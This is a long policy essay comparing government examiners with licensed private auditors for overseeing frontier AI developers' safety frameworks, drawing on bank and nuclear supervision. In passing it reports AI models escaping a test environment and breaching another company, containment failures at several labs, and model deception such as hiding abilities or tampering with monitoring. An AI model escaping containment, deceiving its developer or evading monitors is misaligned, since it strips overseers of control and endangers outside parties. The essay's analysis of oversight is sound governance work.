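# Government supervision or mandated private audits for frontier AI developers

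## What outside review of an AI developer's risk management involves

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of them publish a document explaining how they intend to keep those models from contributing to a catastrophe. In an outside review, people who do not work for the company check the document, the company's compliance with it, or both. Lawmakers are deciding whether the reviewers should be government officials or private auditors hired by the company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether developers follow these documents remain limited, in part because the documents are new, public information is scarce and no standardised external audit exists.

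Such a company is usually called a frontier developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, and its developer as whoever trains it or significantly extends what it can do. Legislators prefer criteria that are easier to measure. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The law's heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those whose revenues, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

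The document is a safety framework, in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. "Severe" usually means catastrophic. SB 53, for example, sets the bar at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The core of a framework is a conditional promise. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. (By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).) *Evaluating AI Providers'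 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme in which a complete framework covers how the company finds risks, how much risk it will accept, how it reduces risk, and who inside the company makes decisions and who oversees the decision-makers.

### Testing a model and reviewing a company

Most outside scrutiny today is testing, in which evaluators give a model tasks, such as writing working exploit code, and record what it can do. Two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that even after years of research, it is difficult to build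 an evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor intends.

Reviewing a company, unlike testing a model, involves finding out who saw the test results, who decided what to do about them, and whether that decision followed the company's own rule. A good test result doesn't answer these questions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is correct for the thing examined but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor might clear the flagship product while engineers use an internal version with broader permissions. The developer might keep the same model but loosen a filter or connect a new tool, so that earlier test results no longer apply. Or the public interface might be well defended while the servers that hold the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are exposed to theft.

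Their remedy is to examine the models and surrounding software, the computing hardware, and the company's governance together. Hardware matters because records of its use can reveal an undisclosed training run. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reach a related conclusion about legislation, which they think should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Testing is still necessary, because reviewers who never examine a model must rely on the company's account of what it can do.

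### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review judges whether the framework, and the way the developer carries it out, is good enough for the risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) separates the two. The distinction matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

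A February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's new coding model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, is an example of a compliance question. In the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, the first launch it had handled that way, and was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's response that those safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests. OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous". Outsiders had only the published documents, while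 a reviewer with access could have examined the proxy tests and asked the internal safety group how it reached its judgment.

They were in the same position in July, after two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and breached another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts said the models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold. But the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and nobody outside could establish whether the exploits in this breach qualified.

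Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, conducted an adequacy review of twelve companies' frameworks, scoring them against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already found among its peers would have scored 54%. The researchers scored only what companies had promised in writing in 2025, and companies may do more or less than they promise.

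Reviews of compliance and reviews of adequacy need different standards. A compliance review uses the standard the developer has supplied, though the reviewer may first have to decide which document applies. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California and EU requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider internal practices, some of which go beyond the law. An adequacy review needs a standard from another source, and there is no agreed one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

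Compliance review alone is weak because a developer's policy can be vague and the developer can change it. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to actions as serious as pausing development, and almost any conduct complies with such wording. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, arguing that one company pausing alone could leave the least careful developers setting the pace. That argument may be right, but a compliance reviewer would not assess it, because the job is to check conduct against whichever version is in force. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes companies for both writing the standards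 and judging themselves against them.

### Two designs, five questions

Government supervision is the continuing examination of a firm by public officials, here called examiners, who have powers to obtain information and discretion to demand changes. Banks and nuclear plants are already supervised this way. Wills writes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that bank supervisors may read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at any level, evaluate a product before it reaches the market, and require changes when something worries them. They need not wait for a formal investigation.

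A private audit mandate legally requires a firm to hire an outside private auditor and give it access. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe their approach to using outside assessors. Under several later US bills, government would license the auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

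Five questions separate the designs.

| Question | Government supervision | Private audit mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines? | Public officials | A private firm, perhaps with specialist subcontractors |
| Who selects the examiner? | The agency | The developer, within whatever limits the law sets |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or regulated firms through a levy | The developer, by fee |
| Who sees the findings? | The agency and the developer; the public seldom does | The developer in full; regulators and the public as far as law or contract provides |
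| Who can order a change? | The agency | Not the auditor. The developer decides, unless a regulator or court acts on the report |

A levy is a compulsory charge on regulated firms that funds the public body overseeing them, so the developer's money pays for the review in many versions of both government supervision and mandated private audits. The designs differ in whether the developer can withhold that money or take it to a competing reviewer. In a client-paid audit, the firm both chooses and pays its auditor. Government examiners' findings are often confidential supervisory information, which the law keeps from the public and often from courts. Capture is a reviewer's drift toward the interests of the firm it checks, and it can affect both government examiners and private auditors.

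Real arrangements can mix features of these types. Anthropic chooses its own external reviewers, but since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has had to approve the choice. At the higher levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

### An invented case

The following case is hypothetical. A developer's framework forbids staff to use any model above a certain hacking-capability threshold, even internally, until the safety team has tested the safeguards meant to stop it from evading its monitors. In March a new model scores above the threshold, and by April engineers are using it to write training code. Two people on the safety team cannot find a record of the test and suspect that a manager skipped it to save time.

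If the developer is under government supervision and the statute covers internal use, the examiners may already know about the model, since Wills expects supervisors to learn of new capabilities and internal deployments before the public does. If they do not, the two employees can tell them. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that applies bank and nuclear supervision practice to AI, says examiners would start with the company's process for managing the risk. It gives the example of a bank supervisor asking, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

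If the answer lacks detail, the examiners demand the March evaluation results, the test plan, the test logs, the message approving internal use and the access records. They also interview the manager and the engineers. If the access records show first use on 9 April and the test log is empty, the examiners can conclude that the developer did not comply.

The agency then decides how to respond. Its examiners can informally tell the company to run the test this week. They can also order it to change the safeguards, or to suspend internal use until the test is done. In an extreme case, the agency could revoke a licence. If the examiners find that the company ran the test but did it poorly, they could require a better one, and they would then be judging the test's adequacy. But the agency can also choose to do very little, and if the examiners have grown too comfortable with the company, the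 public may never learn that there was a problem.

Now put the same developer under a private audit mandate with a yearly compliance audit, due in September. The model has been in use for five months when the auditor arrives. (A mandate could also require an audit whenever a model crosses a threshold, which would shorten the wait.) The auditor first turns the clause into points it can check: did the safety team run the test, and is the approval dated after it? It then asks for evidence, and the result depends heavily on which evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort the possibilities into four tiers:

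- Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show who should have approved the use.
- Procedural sources, such as approval emails and request tickets, show whether anyone did.
- Operational sources include staff interviews and walkthroughs, and here the two employees might speak up. They might also keep quiet, for fear of retaliation or of breaching a confidentiality agreement (a fear they could equally have in front of a government examiner).
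- Technical sources, such as evaluation results and system logs, show whether the test ran at all.

An auditor who sees only the structural tier will probably miss the problem. Similarly, in the lightest audit Brundage and colleagues describe, which lasts weeks and might cost $300,000 to $600,000, the auditor takes company statements largely at face value. Their next level takes months, might cost $1 million or more, and includes release checklists, decision records and interviews across departments. One of its sample conclusions is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed". An auditor who checked this model's release could not conclude that, but auditors at that level work from samples, which might not include this model.

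If the company withholds the logs, the auditor can report that it could not determine compliance. Withholding them may itself break the law, but a regulator would have to enforce it. If the company provides the logs and the test is missing from them, the auditor reports a breach. The board and executives read the full report, and others may get a summary. If the summary is published, it would reach customers and investors, who would not see an examiner's confidential finding. The auditor cannot suspend the model. Homewood and colleagues describe three options for the company at this stage. It can delay nothing, hold certain actions until it complies in key areas, or hold them until it complies in all areas. A law can narrow those choices by penalizing the breach, as California's does with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the safety team did run the test but ran it badly, an auditor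 whose mandate covers only compliance may have no breach to report.

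## The case for government examiners

In the hypothetical case, examiners who found that the safety team had run its test badly could demand a better one, even if nothing in the company's framework required it. Wills bases the argument for supervision on this freedom. A legislature can write a good fixed rule only if it knows in advance what companies should do. With frontier AI it doesn't know, and the companies know more than any agency. Supervision lets officials find out what is happening inside a company before they decide what to ask of it.

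Government examiners need both the power to obtain information and the discretion to order changes. Examiners who can't order changes can't make a company fix the problems they find. If they can order changes but see only the company's standard reports, they will often order the wrong ones, because a company can learn to fill in a familiar form well while the danger lies elsewhere. It is much harder to prepare for an examiner who may ask for any document on any day.

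Continuous contact matters because both sides expect to deal with each other for years. A company that admits a problem may get informal advice, while one that seems to be hiding something can expect a deeper examination. Wills also sees a benefit for innovation, because officials can monitor a speculative risk without prohibiting anything and can pass good safety practices from one developer to another.

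*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the longer article behind Wills's argument, recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. Supporters of private audits would dispute that it meets the first.

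Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, come to a similar view by asking how specific the law should be. They recommend starting with broad principles, for instance that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level, and having regulators closely oversee how each company carries them out. A developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Officials would judge it and correct practices that fell short, and some of them might work permanently in the developer's offices. As good practices became clearer, the law would move towards detailed rules. (US nuclear regulation went the other way, starting with concrete rules that in-house experts wrote and adding principles later.)

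The plan relies on the plausible assumption that judging a safety practice is much easier than specifying the right one in advance. An examiner who doesn't know the ideal test for a safeguard can still see that a company tried only three weak attacks on it. But the examiner needs enough expertise to recognize that the attacks were weak, and Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators currently have limited expertise. They would let agencies borrow outside specialists while urgently building up their own staff. They also want independent third parties to test models and audit whether developers follow their own policies, so government would have the deciding role without doing all the work.

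### How bank examiners work

In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, bases examiners permanently at the largest banks, while British regulators mostly work from their own offices.

Bank supervisors spend much of their time reading. A large bank sends them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its business lines and risk controls, and the supervisory team regularly meets people at the bank, from board members to specialists. Each year the team chooses subjects to examine more closely. For these, examiners check a sample of records and put their conclusions in a letter. They mostly judge how the bank manages a risk and leave the bank responsible for the risk itself. They check the underlying data when the question is important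 enough or when they suspect the bank's summary is misleading.

Examiners also grade the bank. US regulators grade individual banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), based on the quality of management as well as factors such as capital and earnings. The bank is not allowed to publish its grade, but with a poor one it pays more for deposit insurance and regulators may refuse to let it expand.

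When bank examiners want something fixed, they usually write it up as a "matter requiring attention", which goes to the bank's board or management with a deadline. They can do this without going to court, even if the bank hasn't broken a specific rule. If the bank fails to act, the regulator can escalate to a private written agreement, then to a public order or fines, and in serious cases it can remove executives.

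### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. As of 2025, each site typically had at least two, working full time from an office that the plant must provide for free. Under the Commission's rules, residents get the same immediate access as regular employees once they meet the usual identity, radiation and safety requirements, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Residents can read records, watch tests and repairs, sit in on planning meetings and walk into the control room. They don't run the plant, and a resident who objects to what the operators are doing has to raise it with them or with the Commission.

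Nuclear inspection findings escalate by a more fixed procedure than those in banking. Inspectors decide whether a lapse is more than minor. If it is, Commission staff estimate how much it added to the risk of an accident and rate it green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing risk. For many findings the measure is core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and an increase of more than one in ten thousand is red. The plant deals with a green finding through its own repair programme. Worse colours, or several findings together, lead to extra inspection teams and meetings with senior officials, and the Commission can order a plant to shut down. The findings are public, except those on security.

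### The same steps inside an AI company

Wills would start with a law that prohibits certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Each developer would then get a standing team of examiners. If the teams were as large as those at the biggest banks, five developers would need 75 to 100 examiners in all. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) think a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing.

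The regular reports would cover the company's activities, safety measures and test results. Companies could also send some data automatically, such as records of computing use or alerts from the systems that monitor their own AI agents. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* shows roughly how far access could go. To police an international slowdown, it would give American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier companies and let them read, but not alter, the companies' messages, work logs, code and computing records. Ordinary supervision could work with less access than this.

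Examiners might try to reproduce one surprising safety test result. They could ask for the model's written reasoning from the test, or for a version of the model that its developer has not trained to refuse requests, which gives a better idea of what the model can do. If they worked at the company's offices, the government would not need its own copy of the weights, an advantage because supervisors with access to company secrets may attract hackers, as Wills warns. The agency could also ask every developer the same question in the same month, such as who is allowed to switch off the monitoring of internal agents, and compare the answers. Bank supervisors put more effort into such cross-company reviews after the 2008 crisis, because teams that each studied one bank had missed dangers building up between banks.

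Grades would be harder to copy. The Commission can colour-code a finding because engineers can put a number on the risk of core damage. AI has no equivalent, so an examiner who graded a developer's safeguards as deficient would be relying on judgment. Demands for correction would be easier to copy. Examiners could demand that a company have outsiders attack its safeguards by 1 June, and the agency could delay a release if the company did nothing. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) counted three serious federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

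The comparison with banks and nuclear plants is strongest on timing. Developers concentrate their safety tests around releases, but serious failures can happen earlier. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026) reports that by late August 2026, serious containment failures had come to light at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. One of them led to the Hugging Face breach. The UK institute is a government body, so official status does not protect against such accidents. An examiner already inside the company can start asking questions that week, whereas the auditor in the invented case started months later. But a continuous reviewer doesn't have to be a government official. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht wants private evaluators inside the companies all year.

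### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Deciding whether a safety framework is good enough also means deciding how much danger the public must bear for a product. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will not have been customers, and none will have chosen the auditor. This is an argument for having officials who answer to an elected government review whether frameworks are adequate. Wills makes a similar point about the decision to release a risky model, which companies now make themselves and supervisors would make with the public interest in mind.

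Politicians and campaign groups often put the point more bluntly. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Representative Sara Jacobs said of the planned SAFE AI Act in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Both statements are arguments against self-regulation and leave open who should examine the developers. The coalition's letter also calls for mandatory independent audits, without requiring that government officials conduct them.

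Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, a new Commerce Department official would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license private verifiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A commentary in Fortune (2026) says the verifiers would evaluate whether each company's framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. They would be applying a public standard if the minimum requirements define a tolerable level of risk and how to measure it. But if the requirements call for little more than "acceptable" risk, each verifier would in effect set the standard for its own clients.

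Precise requirements will take time to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's policy proposal covered preemption in far more detail than measurement methods, threshold definitions or the institutions that would do the assessing. The institute wrote that much of the work of specifying the last three falls to policymakers.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues against delegation because keeping private verifiers honest requires a government body expert enough to second-guess their technical judgments and independent enough to withstand powerful firms. A government that could reliably field such a body would have much less reason to outsource the work. This argument seems a little too strong, since checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than doing all of them. Weil doesn't conclude that officials should do the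 verifying, and instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, with public oversight of the extreme risks that insurers can't price.

Stein and colleagues compared nine mostly American auditing regimes in other industries and found that public bodies did more of the work where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the audit, gathering the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials only oversee the auditors.

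Frontier AI looks more like aviation on these measures, and Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests that require inside access to a model. For audits of governance and security, which overlap with much of a framework review, they think a private market under public oversight may be more efficient. Their comparison describes who does what in each industry but does not measure whether the arrangement works.

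The argument about public judgment is strong for setting the level of acceptable risk but weak for collecting evidence. Its strength is somewhere in between for applying a vague standard to a particular company. As long as the standards stay vague, whoever applies them has much of the power to set them.

### Discretion, misuse and intrusion

Wills concedes that broad discretion is in tension with the rule of law. Two companies with the same problem might get different treatment, neither can be sure beforehand what will satisfy the examiners, and overzealous officials could delay useful products. Regulatory capture is also a danger, especially when companies can offer examiners much higher salaries.

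Some remedies exist. US law has required bank regulators to offer an internal appeals process since 1994. Agencies can also rotate examiners between companies every few years and temporarily bar them from working for companies they supervised. Schuett and colleagues add that frontier developers are few in number and rich enough to cope with regulatory uncertainty. That addresses the concern about cost, but regulators can still treat a rich company arbitrarily.

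A more cautious approach is to give the government information before giving it much discretion. Bullock (2026), a researcher at LawAI, ranks whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency mandates highest among measures that improve security with little harm to innovation. An agency with only those powers would have less discretion to abuse, but it couldn't have ordered the better test in the invented case.

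Officials could also misuse their access for political ends, for example by passing a company's internal messages to a president who wants to punish its executives or help a rival. An article in Tech Policy Press criticises the current reliance on a few executives' discretion, but argues that a federal review would be no better if intelligence officials staffed it and technology giants influenced it.

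One reply is that the government already intervenes without a supervision law. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a vulnerability that had apparently surprised officials. LawAI takes no view on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials improvised with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Leicht describes a wider pattern in which the executive branch indicates what it wants and developers are too cautious to risk refusing.

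A statute could at least specify who may inspect what, for which purposes, and how a company can appeal. But it would also give a hostile administration permanent access to the company's internal workings, which a one-off export control does not. The statute's limits would restrain only officials who expect someone to enforce them.

Leicht's own objection is that the evaluators' work would be too intrusive for government to do directly. Under Leicht's plan, evaluators would read logs, sit in on company chat channels and request conversations with executives. Leicht compares such government access to China's, where the Communist Party embeds officials in much of the industry. Using private evaluators would keep the people with deep access outside the government's chain of command. Leicht also expects that if security officials joined a company chat channel, employees would stop talking there.

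Supporters of examiners can answer that officials have worked inside American banks and nuclear plants for decades while the companies stayed private, and that examiners need not be on the premises every day. Staff may well become less candid, though. Financial regulators address this by requiring employees to discuss business on company systems that examiners can read, but employees can still talk in person.

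Leicht's plan also keeps less distance from the state than it first appears to. The evaluators would have a direct line to government agencies and little authority of their own, so officials could still ask for the information and would make the decisions. Leicht accepts that the government would also have to oversee the evaluators, which would take some expert staff, though fewer than examining the developers directly. But officials would not see routine material, such as the chat messages and early drafts that an evaluator reads and has no reason to pass on.

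## The case for licensed auditors hired by the developer

Supporters of private auditors usually agree that frontier developers need outside checks and that government should decide what those checks must achieve, but they doubt that government can invent them. Researchers are still working out how to tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when tested. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that public agencies are badly placed to develop such methods, because they aren't set up to take financial risks and their engineers have little incentive to innovate.

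Governments often leave technical details to industry standards bodies, but Hadfield and Clark think this fails too. One international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to set objectives such as fairness and to assess its impacts, but lets the company decide what those terms mean in practice. If industry standards were more detailed, engineers who mostly work for the affected companies would be settling political questions, such as how much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster innovation.

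### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want government to set the goal and private organisations, which they call private regulators, to compete over how to reach it. They use biological weapons as an example. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would cover.

The government first announces when it expects to license red-teaming companies, which attack models to find their weaknesses, and the date by which every frontier developer must hire one. It also sets the required outcome. In the example, a licensed company's work must justify high confidence that even the best available attacks wouldn't make a model more useful to terrorists trying to produce certain toxins. An expert group at the licensing agency decides what "high confidence" means, examines the applicants' methods and licenses the companies whose methods are good enough.

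Developers then choose among the licensed private regulators, and can switch later. The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since they all have to achieve the same outcome. Each designs its own methods, and might write ordinary rules and check compliance, or build software that continually samples what a client's models are doing. Hadfield and Clark would also let private regulators impose requirements and collect fines, whereas the auditors in most other proposals can only report what they find.

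The government audits the private regulators. If one isn't achieving the outcome, the government can attach conditions to its licence, or suspend or revoke it.

This arrangement is meant to attract money and talent. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), an earlier version of the proposal, describes a scenario in which OpenAI's safety and policy team leaves to form a company, proves to governments that its tools work, and then sells them to developers. Investors could back several approaches at once. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer could satisfy governments with different goals without those governments having to agree on common rules.

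This answers much of the worry about private companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. But the hardest judgment in the example stays with the expert group, which has to know what the best attacks are and whether an applicant's methods would reveal them. The scheme outsources the invention of tests and most of the work of testing, but Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still have to recruit technical experts.

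### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows heavily from regulatory markets but makes joining voluntary, so it doesn't mandate private audits. A government commission would license several private bodies. A developer that joined one would have to meet its published safety and security standards and be audited each year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages under tort law. Fathom, which promotes IVOs and where Ball was a fellow, also describes certification as voluntary.

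The protection has limits. A developer would still be liable if its model escaped during testing and defrauded people. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and consumer protection and civil rights laws would apply as before.

Ball compares frontier developers to phone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because the fraudster used a phone. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer can train a model to refuse a dangerous request and a phone company can't do anything similar with a call. Ball also suggests that legislators could weaken or remove the protection above some level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Without such a limit, a certified developer that had been merely careless would be protected even after the kind of catastrophe safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

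Ball's main worry about a single government regulator isn't that AI companies would capture it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and many others whose work AI threatens would have one place to lobby for rules that slow it down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review a model's output. Ball also expects Congress to underfund the regulator. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips had support from both parties, yet in 2025 it was short of money and using outdated computer systems. (Ball doesn't count hiring as a special weakness of government, since the British and American AI institutes had by most accounts recruited able people.)

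The same lobbyists could try to influence the commission that licenses the private bodies. Ball would therefore limit the commission to approving, investigating and removing licensees, with no broad power to write rules.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues focus more on how reliable auditors' conclusions are than on how auditors compete. Their January 2026 proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, each giving auditors deeper access than the one before.

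| Level | Time and access | What auditors do | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, plus a little internal information | Test for dangerous capabilities and interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; systems the company hasn't disclosed |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, training log samples, decision records and staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs |
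| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Monitor continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several separate teams, with inspections at short notice | Verify the hardware and use tamper-evident records to look for deliberate cheating | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

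Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider one of the first level 1 audits to be a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit evaluation group. The top two levels were still research projects when they wrote. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if serious investment began soon. They also thought either could cost several million dollars a year.

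An auditor at level 3 could have caught the missing safeguard test in the hypothetical case within days, because it would have been reviewing the decision to use the model internally. Such an auditor would resemble a team of bank examiners, but without the power to order changes. It would also no longer be paid by the developer, because audits at this level must be funded by someone else.

Proponents prefer private auditors partly because most governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise and to adapt to new kinds of models. They also don't want any single institution to control AI oversight. Governments already regulate, enforce the law and run national security policy, so having someone else do the audits keeps power less concentrated. An auditor that works with several developers can also pass good practices between them, though Wills points out that a supervisor can do this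 too.

Government would still have a large role. It would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, and punish negligent or misleading audits. Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Government would probably also need to take part in Level 4 audits, because they might require secret national security information.

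### Evaluators inside the company

Leicht starts from a more immediate problem: the government has no good way to find out what happened when something goes wrong at an AI company. Developers sometimes invite outside evaluators in, but Leicht complains that these evaluators have had only six days to investigate and have then had to explain how much they weren't allowed to do. Leicht would give evaluators secure access to investigate incidents and keep some of them inside the companies permanently.

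Besides keeping officials out of private companies, this approach would draw on existing expertise. Leicht thinks the best outside evaluators are already better at this work than anyone in government and can hire faster. They also know the safety teams well enough to tell when someone is joking. Several parts of the government, including the White House, Treasury and Commerce, want to run AI policy, and expertise built in one could be wasted if another takes charge. Outside evaluators could work for whichever one does.

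The plan could start without a new law. The White House would tell developers that it wanted them to let evaluators in, and Leicht doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would risk their planned share sales by suing. Leicht calls this approach to governing objectionable and would prefer legislation, but doubts that Congress will act in time.

Evaluators who get on well with a company may be reluctant to criticise it. Leicht replies that this is a bigger problem now, while companies can decide whether to be evaluated, and that evaluators can risk losing some goodwill once government requires the evaluations. That seems right, but losing goodwill would weaken one of the plan's advantages, employees' openness with evaluators. If evaluators start to behave like inspectors, employees may become as guarded with them as Leicht expects them to be with officials.

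### Competition and leniency

A developer choosing between two licensed auditors has a reason to prefer the one that finds fewer problems. Weil objects to this conflict of interest, and Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* warns that audit quality could fall unless the market has clear rules.

In theory, licensing solves the problem, because an auditor that cut corners would miss the required outcome and lose its licence, and its rivals would have a reason to report it. But this depends on whether government notices and is willing to act. Clark and Hadfield use the credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US financial rules relied on the agencies' ratings, but government hardly supervised the agencies. The rules came to rely on the ratings so heavily that government couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's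 approval. Clark and Hadfield conclude that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards.

Ball tries to give developers a reason to avoid a private auditing body they know to be lenient. Suppose two developers join the most lenient body, and one of them releases a model that causes a major harm. The commission can revoke the body's licence, and if it does, the other developer also loses its legal protection.

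This might deter the worst behaviour. But Ball describes it as a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, so it would do little about an auditor that regularly accepts slightly weak tests. It is also hardest to use when it matters most, because if half the industry has joined the same body, the commission has to strip all those developers of their protection at once.

### Disasters that haven't happened

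Regulatory markets work best when government can count the outcomes. If the cars that one private regulator oversees crash more often than other cars, that regulator is probably doing a bad job. Private regulators of frontier AI are harder to judge this way because the outcomes that matter most are rare and catastrophic.

Suppose the clients of a careful private regulator together have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while the clients of a careless one have a one-in-a-hundred chance. After ten years, there is still about a 90% chance that none of the careless regulator's clients has caused a catastrophe. If one has, the government learns that the regulator was careless through the kind of disaster the scheme was supposed to prevent.

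Nobody can observe the terrorist attacks that didn't happen, so the expert group in the biological weapons example judges how good the red-teaming is. Hadfield and Clark call this a focus on outcomes, but it is closer to inspecting the auditor's work. They expect the general principle to become more detailed over time, possibly with specific measurements.

Their discussion of drones offers a more promising idea, that government could test a private regulator's procedures by attacking the systems it has approved. For frontier AI, a small government team could try to get dangerous help from a sample of approved models. If the team often succeeded where the licensed auditor had reported no problem, the agency would have good evidence against the auditor long before a catastrophe. This would work well for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, but it would reveal much less about whether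 an auditor had overlooked a bad decision-making process inside the company.

### A market with five customers

Hadfield and Clark suggest that government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. That would greatly reduce the work of oversight in many uses of AI. But if there are only five frontier developers, a market with five private regulators leaves government with just as many organisations to oversee.

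It is also doubtful whether so few developers could support a real market. Each private regulator needs several clients that it could lose, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this is difficult when only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Regulatory markets could therefore end up with one or two established firms. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such markets formally, does not settle whether existing institutions would divide the market among themselves.

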